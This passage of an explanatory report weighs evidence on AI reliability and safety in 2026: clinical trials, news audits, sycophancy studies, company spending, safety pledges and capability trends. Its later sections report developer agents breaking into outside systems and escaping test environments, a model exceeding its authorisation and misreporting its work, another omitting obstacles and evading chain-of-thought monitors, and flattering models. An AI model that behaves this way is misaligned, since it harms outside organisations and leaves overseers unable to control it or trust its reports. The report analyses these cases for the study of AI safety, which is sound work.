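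It could even do worse if it were slower. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it responded quickly, and clinicians find it hard to change a plan once they have explained it to the patient. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version of AI Consult for help, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then made it run automatically. Korom and colleagues argue that the main obstacle in medical AI is now getting models used in clinics, not building better ones. If they are right, research on how clinicians use AI could help patients more than research on the models.

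Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult for the referral. This case is a reason to take the tool seriously, but the trial was needed to find out how often the tool changes patients' outcomes.

Both studies compared GPT-4o with no AI, so neither shows whether deployed models are getting better. To measure progress, a clinic would have to give some staff an older model and others a newer one.

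### Repeated audits of news answers

In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from public broadcasters in many countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found a significant fault in nearly half of the answers, most often in the sourcing. The answers that the BBC reviewed had fewer significant faults than those in a round it had run several months earlier, which suggests improvement, though the gap between the rounds was too short to establish a trend.

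By contrast, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that when it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, they repeated the claims about twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. Over the same period, the chatbots stopped declining to answer. A chatbot that searches the web can respond to almost any question about the news, but it may find a false claim on an unreliable site and repeat it.

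These results are compatible because the broadcasters asked ordinary questions about the news, while NewsGuard looks for subjects on which false information is already spreading. Search can make a chatbot better at answering ordinary questions but more likely to repeat false claims on those subjects.

### Fewer errors per answer, more errors in total

Recent models rarely invent references in laboratory retests, yet more fake references are appearing in published papers. According to UA.News, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told Nature that the increase since 2023 is probably due to wider use of language models, including older ones.

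A model can become more reliable while the total number of its errors grows. Suppose people use a model to produce a million references and 5 per cent are fake, which makes 50,000 fakes. If the error rate then falls to 1 per cent while use grows to 10 million references, there will be 100,000 fakes, twice as many for editors to find.

People who keep using old models can also account for a large share of the errors. If a new model invents 1 per cent of its references and an old one 20 per cent, and a tenth of all references come from the old model, the overall rate is 2.9 per cent. The old model then produces about two thirds of the invented references, so getting people to stop using it would help more than perfecting the new one.

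Courts also receive filings that cite cases invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, and it has grown quickly since 2023. The database shows that the harm is real and that those responsible range from people representing themselves to large law firms. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and checked properly. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so the database would grow even if people filed no more of them than before.

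The same arithmetic applies to mental health. In October 2025, about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users had conversations that suggested plans to harm themselves, which Platformer calculated was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) was 1.35 million, based on 900 million users. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion users, which would mean over 1.5 million people if the share stayed the same. These figures count people in distress, most of whom may have received a good answer.

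Here, though, the improvement could easily outweigh the growth in use. If faulty responses really became 65 per cent rarer, the number of conversations would have to nearly triple to produce as many faulty responses as before. The number of weekly users rose by about a quarter in the following year. People may also use ChatGPT more often, but conversations per user would have to more than double to cancel the gain.

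Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer needs to know the failure rate, but courts, journals and crisis services have to deal with the total number of failures and may need more staff even while the models improve.

### Agents that reached outside systems

Agents run by AI developers reached outside systems without permission several times in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, and an agent reached a Medicare portal (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme).

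A single confirmed case can disprove a claim that something can't happen. These cases show that agents can cross a boundary their developer believed was secure, and can harm people who never agreed to take part. Investigators can also trace how a particular failure happened, which they can't do from an average test score.

A handful of cases is poor evidence of a trend. If three independent incidents were equally likely to fall in either of two years, all three would fall in the second year one time in eight. The number of incidents can also rise because developers run more agents for longer, notice a larger share of incidents, or disclose them more readily. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many hours the agents ran with a chance to reach an outside system, and developers rarely publish this.

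The severity of incidents may be informative even when their number is not. A rise in completed attacks may reflect greater skill rather than a stronger tendency to misbehave, as in AISI's simulation, but the public would be less safe either way.

These agents were also the developers' own experiments, not products that customers had bought. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how well the companies control such experiments than of how safe deployed models are. They matter to customers mainly because the same models, or closely related ones, may later go on sale.

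Deaths linked to chatbots are similarly hard to interpret. Digital Trends cites a Wall Street Journal report that connected at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and at least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o. The conversations can show whether the model encouraged a particular person. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some people who die by suicide will have used it shortly before, whether or not it influenced them. A count of deaths therefore can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.

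### Why the product may differ from the model that researchers test

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of questions. The public mostly uses an app or website, where the provider's instructions, filters and memory can change how the same model behaves.

The differences can be large, as in ChatGPT. When GPT-5 was released, a router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each message, and users who reached their limit got a smaller model. Web search was on by default in ChatGPT, but many programs that use the API don't search the web. OpenAI left system-level safeguards out of its August 2026 safety tests of GPT-5.6, as it did in many of its tests of Astra.

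Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, measured the difference for four products. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They counted four kinds of sycophancy: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of the situation, and taking the user's side whichever side that was. To measure the last kind, they presented the same conflict from both people's points of view and checked whether the model told both people they had done nothing wrong.

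| Product | Sycophantic responses through the API | Sycophantic responses in the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6 per cent | 81.6 per cent |
| Claude | 45.4 per cent | 63.8 per cent |
| Gemini | 47.1 per cent | 57.4 per cent |
| DeepSeek | 68.3 per cent | 60.5 per cent |

Three of the four products were more sycophantic than their API versions. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because it took both sides of the same conflict in 82.3 per cent of cases through the API but in only 43 per cent on its website. Klem and Peters sent each question to the consumer products three times, and 15 of their 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion every time, so chance variation probably doesn't explain the differences.

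The comparison did not show which feature of the products caused the difference between the apps and the API. Providers often instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, which may encourage flattery. Some of the behaviour counted as sycophantic may be ordinary tact, such as telling a man that his jealousy is understandable before explaining why he behaved badly. Taking both sides is harder to defend, and ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API.

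Transluce looked for a similar difference between consumer apps and the API in conversations with people in crisis. It found that the apps showed banners directing users to sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer. This weakens a common defence of poor test results, that the finished product has protections the test left out.

A constant difference between the app and the API would not affect comparisons between generations, but a study by Kirgis and others, which Klem and Peters describe, suggests that the difference changes. The average intensity of GPT-4o's sycophancy was 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored about 0.77 in both. The API results therefore show a fall of 61 per cent, while people who used ChatGPT would have seen a fall of 53 per cent.

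## How companies divide effort between products and research

The leading AI companies do not regularly publish how much they spend on making their models more reliable or safer. Outsiders try to estimate it from the companies' papers, computing bills and survey answers, all of which leave out much of this work.

### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. When institutions wrote a paper together, each got credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

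By this count, safety and reliability made up a larger share of companies' papers (16 per cent) than of universities' (12 per cent). But Strauss and colleagues worry about the choice of topics. Corporate research concentrates on testing models before release and on alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Only 4 per cent of corporate papers and 6 per cent of academic ones dealt with high-risk uses and faults such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Only four papers in the whole collection covered moderation and filtering, although providers rely on both.

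For four of the subjects, the table shows the number of papers from each group and their share of all the group's papers on generative AI.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination and coding errors | 24 (1.6 per cent) | 28 (0.8 per cent) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6 per cent) | 53 (1.5 per cent) |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 (0.5 per cent) | 53 (1.5 per cent) |
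| Behaviour, including sycophancy, persuasion and addiction | 6 (0.4 per cent) | 16 (0.4 per cent) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. One would expect this if companies study the errors that paying users notice and leave research on harm to third parties to others. But the number of papers is small, and universities may write more about medicine simply because many have medical schools.

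The researchers found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words, so a paper on calibration that never mentions hallucination or factual errors would not count towards accuracy. They also left out system cards, such as the one where OpenAI reported how much less sycophantic GPT-5 was in ordinary use.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and a belief among researchers that the greatest danger comes from the model becoming autonomous. That belief would draw effort towards alignment and away from everyday harms even in a company with no competitors. Counts of papers can't separate the two causes.

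*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to judge, from titles alone, whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. Over time, the share judged to be about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety research.

The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A comment on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had apparently not searched. Finke also acknowledged that the analysis's biggest fault was counting every post equally, since one may report a week's work and another a year's.

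Another commenter made a more basic objection, that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, though many still publish safety work. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year, and publishes 15 of each. Safety then makes up half of its papers but only a fifth of its projects. If the company publishes only five capability papers the next year, the safety share of its papers will rise to 75 per cent even if its research hasn't changed. Strauss and colleagues found that public research had declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cited a report that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. A company's share of safety papers may therefore rise only because it is publishing less of its capability research.

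### Where the computing power goes

Spending on computing also covers unpublished work. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending, using figures the company had shown to investors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
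|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | About $6.8 billion | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training and research | About $5 billion | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion |
| Share for training and research | About 74 per cent | At least 51 per cent | At least 66 per cent |

Anthropic spent the remainder, at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, on free access to Claude. The figures for training and research are the outlet's estimates and include the cost of Claude's use by Anthropic's staff.

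OpenAI reported $1 billion of research computing as one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the amount. A three-year period would raise training and research from 74 to 77 per cent of the total, so the guess makes little difference. The investor documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the final quarter. They probably also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

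Both companies therefore use more computing power to develop models than to serve them. At Anthropic, the share for development grew while sales were growing rapidly, and Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that customers wanted more computing power than it had. Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for all purposes, so it could presumably have sold more of it. This is evidence against the simple idea that products crowd out research.

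Epoch AI estimates that final training runs for released models took only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. The other 90 per cent went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and other development work. Most of this research is probably aimed at the next product, so the spending is weak evidence of work on safety. The estimate doesn't show how much of it concerned hallucination or misuse.

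Some safety work also counts as effort on products. OpenAI runs a monitor for misconduct whenever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A company that doubled such monitoring would seem to be moving resources from research to products.

Spending on safety research can also grow quickly while its share of the budget stays constant. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If it gave 1 per cent of that budget to safety research in both years, the amount would rise from about $170 million to $500 million. That could still be too little if the risks grew faster than the spending.

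### What the safety index measures

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies using public evidence and a survey about their safety teams, testing and internal rules. In its July 2026 index, Anthropic received an overall grade of C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition.

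The grades measure how responsibly a company behaves, which is much broader than how much research it does. The 37 indicators include watermarks, military contracts and protection for whistleblowers. Only two directly concern safety research, one for the company's own technical work and one for its support of outside researchers. Both are in the existential safety category, which covers preventing catastrophes that threaten humanity. No company scored above a D+ in that category. A company could hire many more people to work on hallucination without changing its grade much.

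Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and the other four did not. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but they had less evidence to examine because xAI didn't answer. Even a full list of safety staff would be hard to interpret, because many of the people who determine how safe a model is work on post-training.

### Why post-training fits neither category

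Training an agent to stay within its instructions makes it both safer and a better product. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used better behaviour as a selling point, describing the model as its most aligned and telling customers they could delegate tasks with more confidence.

Alignment research and product development have overlapped since the first products. Alignment researchers studied training on people's preferences before the method helped turn a text predictor into a usable chatbot. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping bring both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence.

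An accountant also cannot divide the cost of a training run between products and research, because the same run may reward working code, a pleasant tone and the refusal of dangerous requests. The confidence reward that Damani and colleagues tested adds one term to a calculation that the training performs anyway. Suppose a run costs $100 million and the new term adds $1 million. The company could report $100 million of reliability research, or $1 million, or none if it treats all post-training as product development. It could defend any of these figures, and a company that wanted to look generous would report the largest.

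Training a model to please users and training it to be honest can also use nearly identical code and cost nearly the same in computing. So the amount a company spends on post-training is less useful to know than which behavior it rewards in training, and commercial pressure could lead it to reward either one.

### How competition could starve the research

Companies release models so quickly that slow research may come too late. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra arrived a little under two months after OpenAI's previous major family of models. Researchers can't complete a study that follows agents for several months in that time. Testers also have less time with each model, which was one reason Apollo Research drew no firm conclusion from Astra's low rates of misconduct.

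Competition on benchmarks adds to the pressure. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it advertised that the model scored higher than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An improvement that such tests don't measure doesn't help a company in these comparisons, and one that makes a model abstain more often can lower its score on tests that reward guessing.

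Customers may want the wrong behaviour from models. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Myra Cheng and others found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. If people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, for example, the models would endorse about 60.

Cheng and others then ran experiments with about 2,400 participants, some of whom discussed conflicts from their own lives. Flattering answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

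A company that removes flattery from its models may therefore lose users to a rival that doesn't. But the experiments measured preferences after brief exchanges, and people might feel differently after months of bad advice. The study also does not show how heavily companies weigh such ratings.

### How customers could pay for the research

Customers now provide much of the money for this research. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its spending on computing for training and research grew about fivefold. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year on its products, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

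A business that lets an agent handle its accounts loses money when the agent makes mistakes, so it has good reason to pay for a dependable one. In Anthropic's survey of more than 80,000 Claude users, unreliability was the most common concern. The respondents aren't a sample of the public, but a company has most reason to listen to its own users' complaints. However, the survey did not test whether people would pay more, or wait longer for an answer, to get fewer errors.

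Companies also learn from customers about faults that appear only in use. Strauss and colleagues agree that companies have by far the best view of these faults, but they see a drawback, because records that reveal a fault may also help someone sue the company or persuade a regulator to act. A company can therefore learn about faults from its customers without sharing what it learns.

A company's incentive to fix errors depends on whether customers can see them. Suppose one agent fails at 1 per cent of tasks and a better one at 0.5 per cent, and a business tries each on 200 tasks. It should expect two failures from the first and one from the second. But in such a trial, the worse agent has about a 39 per cent chance of failing no more often than the better one. The customer may then choose the cheaper or faster agent, and the company that halved its failure rate gains nothing from doing so.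 Large customers can run longer trials, but ordinary users mostly have to rely on impressions.

If competition takes resources away from the research, companies would be expected to abandon safety work when it delays a product. But if customers pay for the research, companies would accept delays to fix faults that would lose them business. Both accounts can be checked against several decisions companies have made since 2023.

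### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power and OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

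This is the clearest evidence that the research got too few resources, though it comes mainly from former employees or anonymous sources. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. It has not published how much computing power those groups used for that work, and because post-training is hard to classify, it could defend a wide range of figures.

The pledge also covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the company could have kept it in full while devoting a shrinking share of its computing to the problem. If that computing was worth $2 billion, a fifth of it would be $400 million, or $100 million a year over four years. That is about 1.5 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, and 0.2 per cent of the $50 billion planned for 2026.

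### The version of GPT-4o that flattered too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains how the fault reached users.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not include one for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

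Until the release, events went as the results of Cheng and others would suggest. OpenAI trained the model on what users liked, which made it flatter them, and then took their approval as a sign that the model was ready. After the release, customers helped to correct the fault. Within days, public ridicule made the sycophancy a problem for OpenAI, and the company promised to test for it before future releases.

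But customers wanted different things. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Demand can therefore lead companies to remove flattery crude enough to embarrass people but keep a milder kind that they enjoy.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

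A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take its customers and its influence over how the industry develops, and the world may be no safer. But a condition of this kind is least likely to be met when companies are racing. Two companies that are level would both carry on, since neither has a lead. If one pulls ahead and pauses, its lead shrinks until it has grounds to start again.

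The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development within days of each other in mid-2026. The proposals depended on companies in several countries stopping together on terms that others could verify, and no company offered to pause first.

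The rewrite is good evidence that competition can override even a written safety commitment when keeping it would require a company to give up its market position and no customer is asking for it. It is not evidence that Anthropic stopped working on hallucination or sycophancy, because these policies mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

Anthropic's legal form is meant to limit that pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. But the duty to balance interests doesn't require any particular amount of research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as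 saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

A government can stop a product without waiting for competitors to act. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic had already added safeguards to the model, so officials and the company judged the same risk differently.

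### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI voluntarily paused work twice in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and used the time to improve security, isolation and monitoring, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

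The second, broader pause began after an agent in training, which should have had no internet access, reached an outside chatbot. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. The company did not publish the details until later that month.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its closed research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own systems. They escaped from the environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the faults and found no easy way an agent could have escaped unnoticed by the company's monitors. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed this.

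OpenAI also decided to train its most advanced models without any internet access for now. The post quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* gives "the current state of alignment research" as one reason. OpenAI was in effect admitting that it could not yet rely on training to make its agents respect a boundary, and had to build a stronger one. The eleven-day pause gave OpenAI time for urgent security work, and some of the findings will help other users of the same software, but it was too short for much research into why agents try to get out.

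The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 7 per cent of a year, and each covered only part of OpenAI's work. Even so, a company that cared only about its next release would have had little reason to stop training. Both pauses followed intrusions into systems outside OpenAI, which exposed it to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. The pauses therefore don't show whether OpenAI would stop training over a fault that no outsider could see.

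### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because the fault was in the model's ordinary work. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Business customers care about both, so an agent that exceeds its authority and then misreports its work is hard to sell as well as dangerous. OpenAI gave up a planned release during close competition with Anthropic, which is what the more hopeful account of commerce predicts.

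OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, though the timing may be a coincidence. The results it published with the model are less encouraging than its decision to wait. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Failure to report honestly was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1.

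OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on safety, because models are becoming harder to test and taking on riskier work. That is plausible, but the published results don't show how far behind it has fallen.

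The delay of nearly two months therefore didn't produce a model that clearly behaved better than the one customers already had, though it may have spared them a worse one. The summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show how much of the original fault OpenAI fixed during the delay.

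## Trend data and expert judgement on whether progress is levelling off

OpenAI's November 2026 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. Results like this lead people to say that AI progress is levelling off. They may mean that larger training runs bring smaller gains than before, that models' overall capability has nearly stopped rising, or that models are becoming more capable without becoming more reliable. People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another, even though one can be true when another is false. For example, a developer could gain little from a larger training run but still improve its model greatly by teaching it to reason in steps, and the improved model could solve harder problems while being just as erratic as the old one.

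### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model's error falls as developers use more computing power, more data or a larger network. Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published the best-known early version in 2020. Their measure of error was the loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In simplified form,

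error = a × C^(−b)

where C is the computing power used in training and a and b are constants. Kaplan and others found that b was about 0.05. To halve the error, a developer would have to multiply the computing by 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million.

| Computing multiplied by | Fall in error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 per cent |
| 10 | 10.9 per cent |
| 100 | 20.6 per cent |
| 1,000 | 29.2 per cent |
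| 1,048,576 | 50 per cent |

The scaling law predicts diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in computing removes the same 11 per cent of the remaining error, but going from 1 to 10 units takes 9 more units and going from 10 to 100 takes 90. A developer who complains of falling returns may therefore be describing what the law predicts. If the law had broken down, the error would be larger than predicted for a given amount of computing. A shortage of good text could cause this, because the law assumes that developers have enough data to go with the computing.

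Progress can still be fast, because the formula describes one method of training and developers keep changing the method. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. Two years at that pace is equivalent to an eightfold increase in computing. Developers have also added training that rewards correct reasoning, given models more time to think before they answer, and connected them to tools. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in the HalluHard test. If the hallucination rate followed the formula above, halving it through larger training runs alone would have taken a million times the computing.

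The loss is also a poor guide to what users notice. A small fall in the chance of error at each step can greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing a long task. But a model can predict text better and still get an obscure birthday wrong, because the lower bounds on hallucination depend on which facts the training text contains.

### Capability on a common scale

To see whether capability is levelling off, researchers need to compare models released years apart, but ordinary tests don't stay useful that long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon score very highly on each new test, so researchers write a harder one, whose scores they can't compare with the old ones.

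Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, using a statistical model that jointly estimates each language model's ability and each test's difficulty. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026).

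The best score has been rising faster rather than levelling off. It rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to around April 2024 and found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster afterwards. The points have no natural meaning, however, so a 15-point rise does not mean that a model is 15 per cent better at anything.

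METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. The original tasks ranged from ones that take a few seconds to research problems on which experts spend eight hours. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, METR's chart shows the horizon at 80 per cent success growing from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. If "a few seconds" means five, the horizon doubled between 11 and 12 times in about six years, or roughly every six months.

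Recent growth has been faster. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time of the 50 per cent horizon since 2024 at 89 days, though a later correction reduced the newest models' horizons by up to a fifth. Other estimates made in 2026 are closer to four months. The Capabilities Index implies a similar rate. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures depend mostly on tasks that a program can mark.

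A longer 80 per cent horizon is one kind of gain in reliability, since agents now usually complete tasks that were once too long for them. But it doesn't show that they have become consistent. The Princeton team found only small gains in reliability, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model's horizon was just 27 minutes at 80 per cent success.

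Companies may now have more reason to close that gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models improved rapidly in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics during 2025, and that the best models became closer in performance. It argues that when rivals are about equally capable, they compete more on cost, reliability and usefulness.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public trend data leave out unreleased models. METR therefore spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

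METR's main conclusion, quoted by Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

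Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra speed, the company would have moved at 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

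Employees gave a far higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling. If half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments that AI doesn't shorten, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. According to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, AI mostly assisted human researchers and could not yet make essential contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

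The estimate of 1.9 also depends on which models the analyst includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are added. One reason for the drop could be that Anthropic was catching up. If a company starts 10 points behind the leader and draws level while the leader gains 15, the company has gained 25, although the best available model has improved no faster than usual. Naam believes that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration was catch-up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

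METR gives two further reasons why the true acceleration may be smaller. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. These are good reasons to doubt that the pace has doubled, but they are weak evidence for a plateau because even the lowest published estimate is slightly above the old pace.

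Outsiders can't examine most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

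Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published more of its own data. METR doesn't take payment from the companies it evaluates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but they give it access to models and free use of them.

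Not all of this progress had reached customers, because METR's figure of 1.9 includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. The Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, which left out the newest ones, gave 1.7. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue that the released models alone show one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before.

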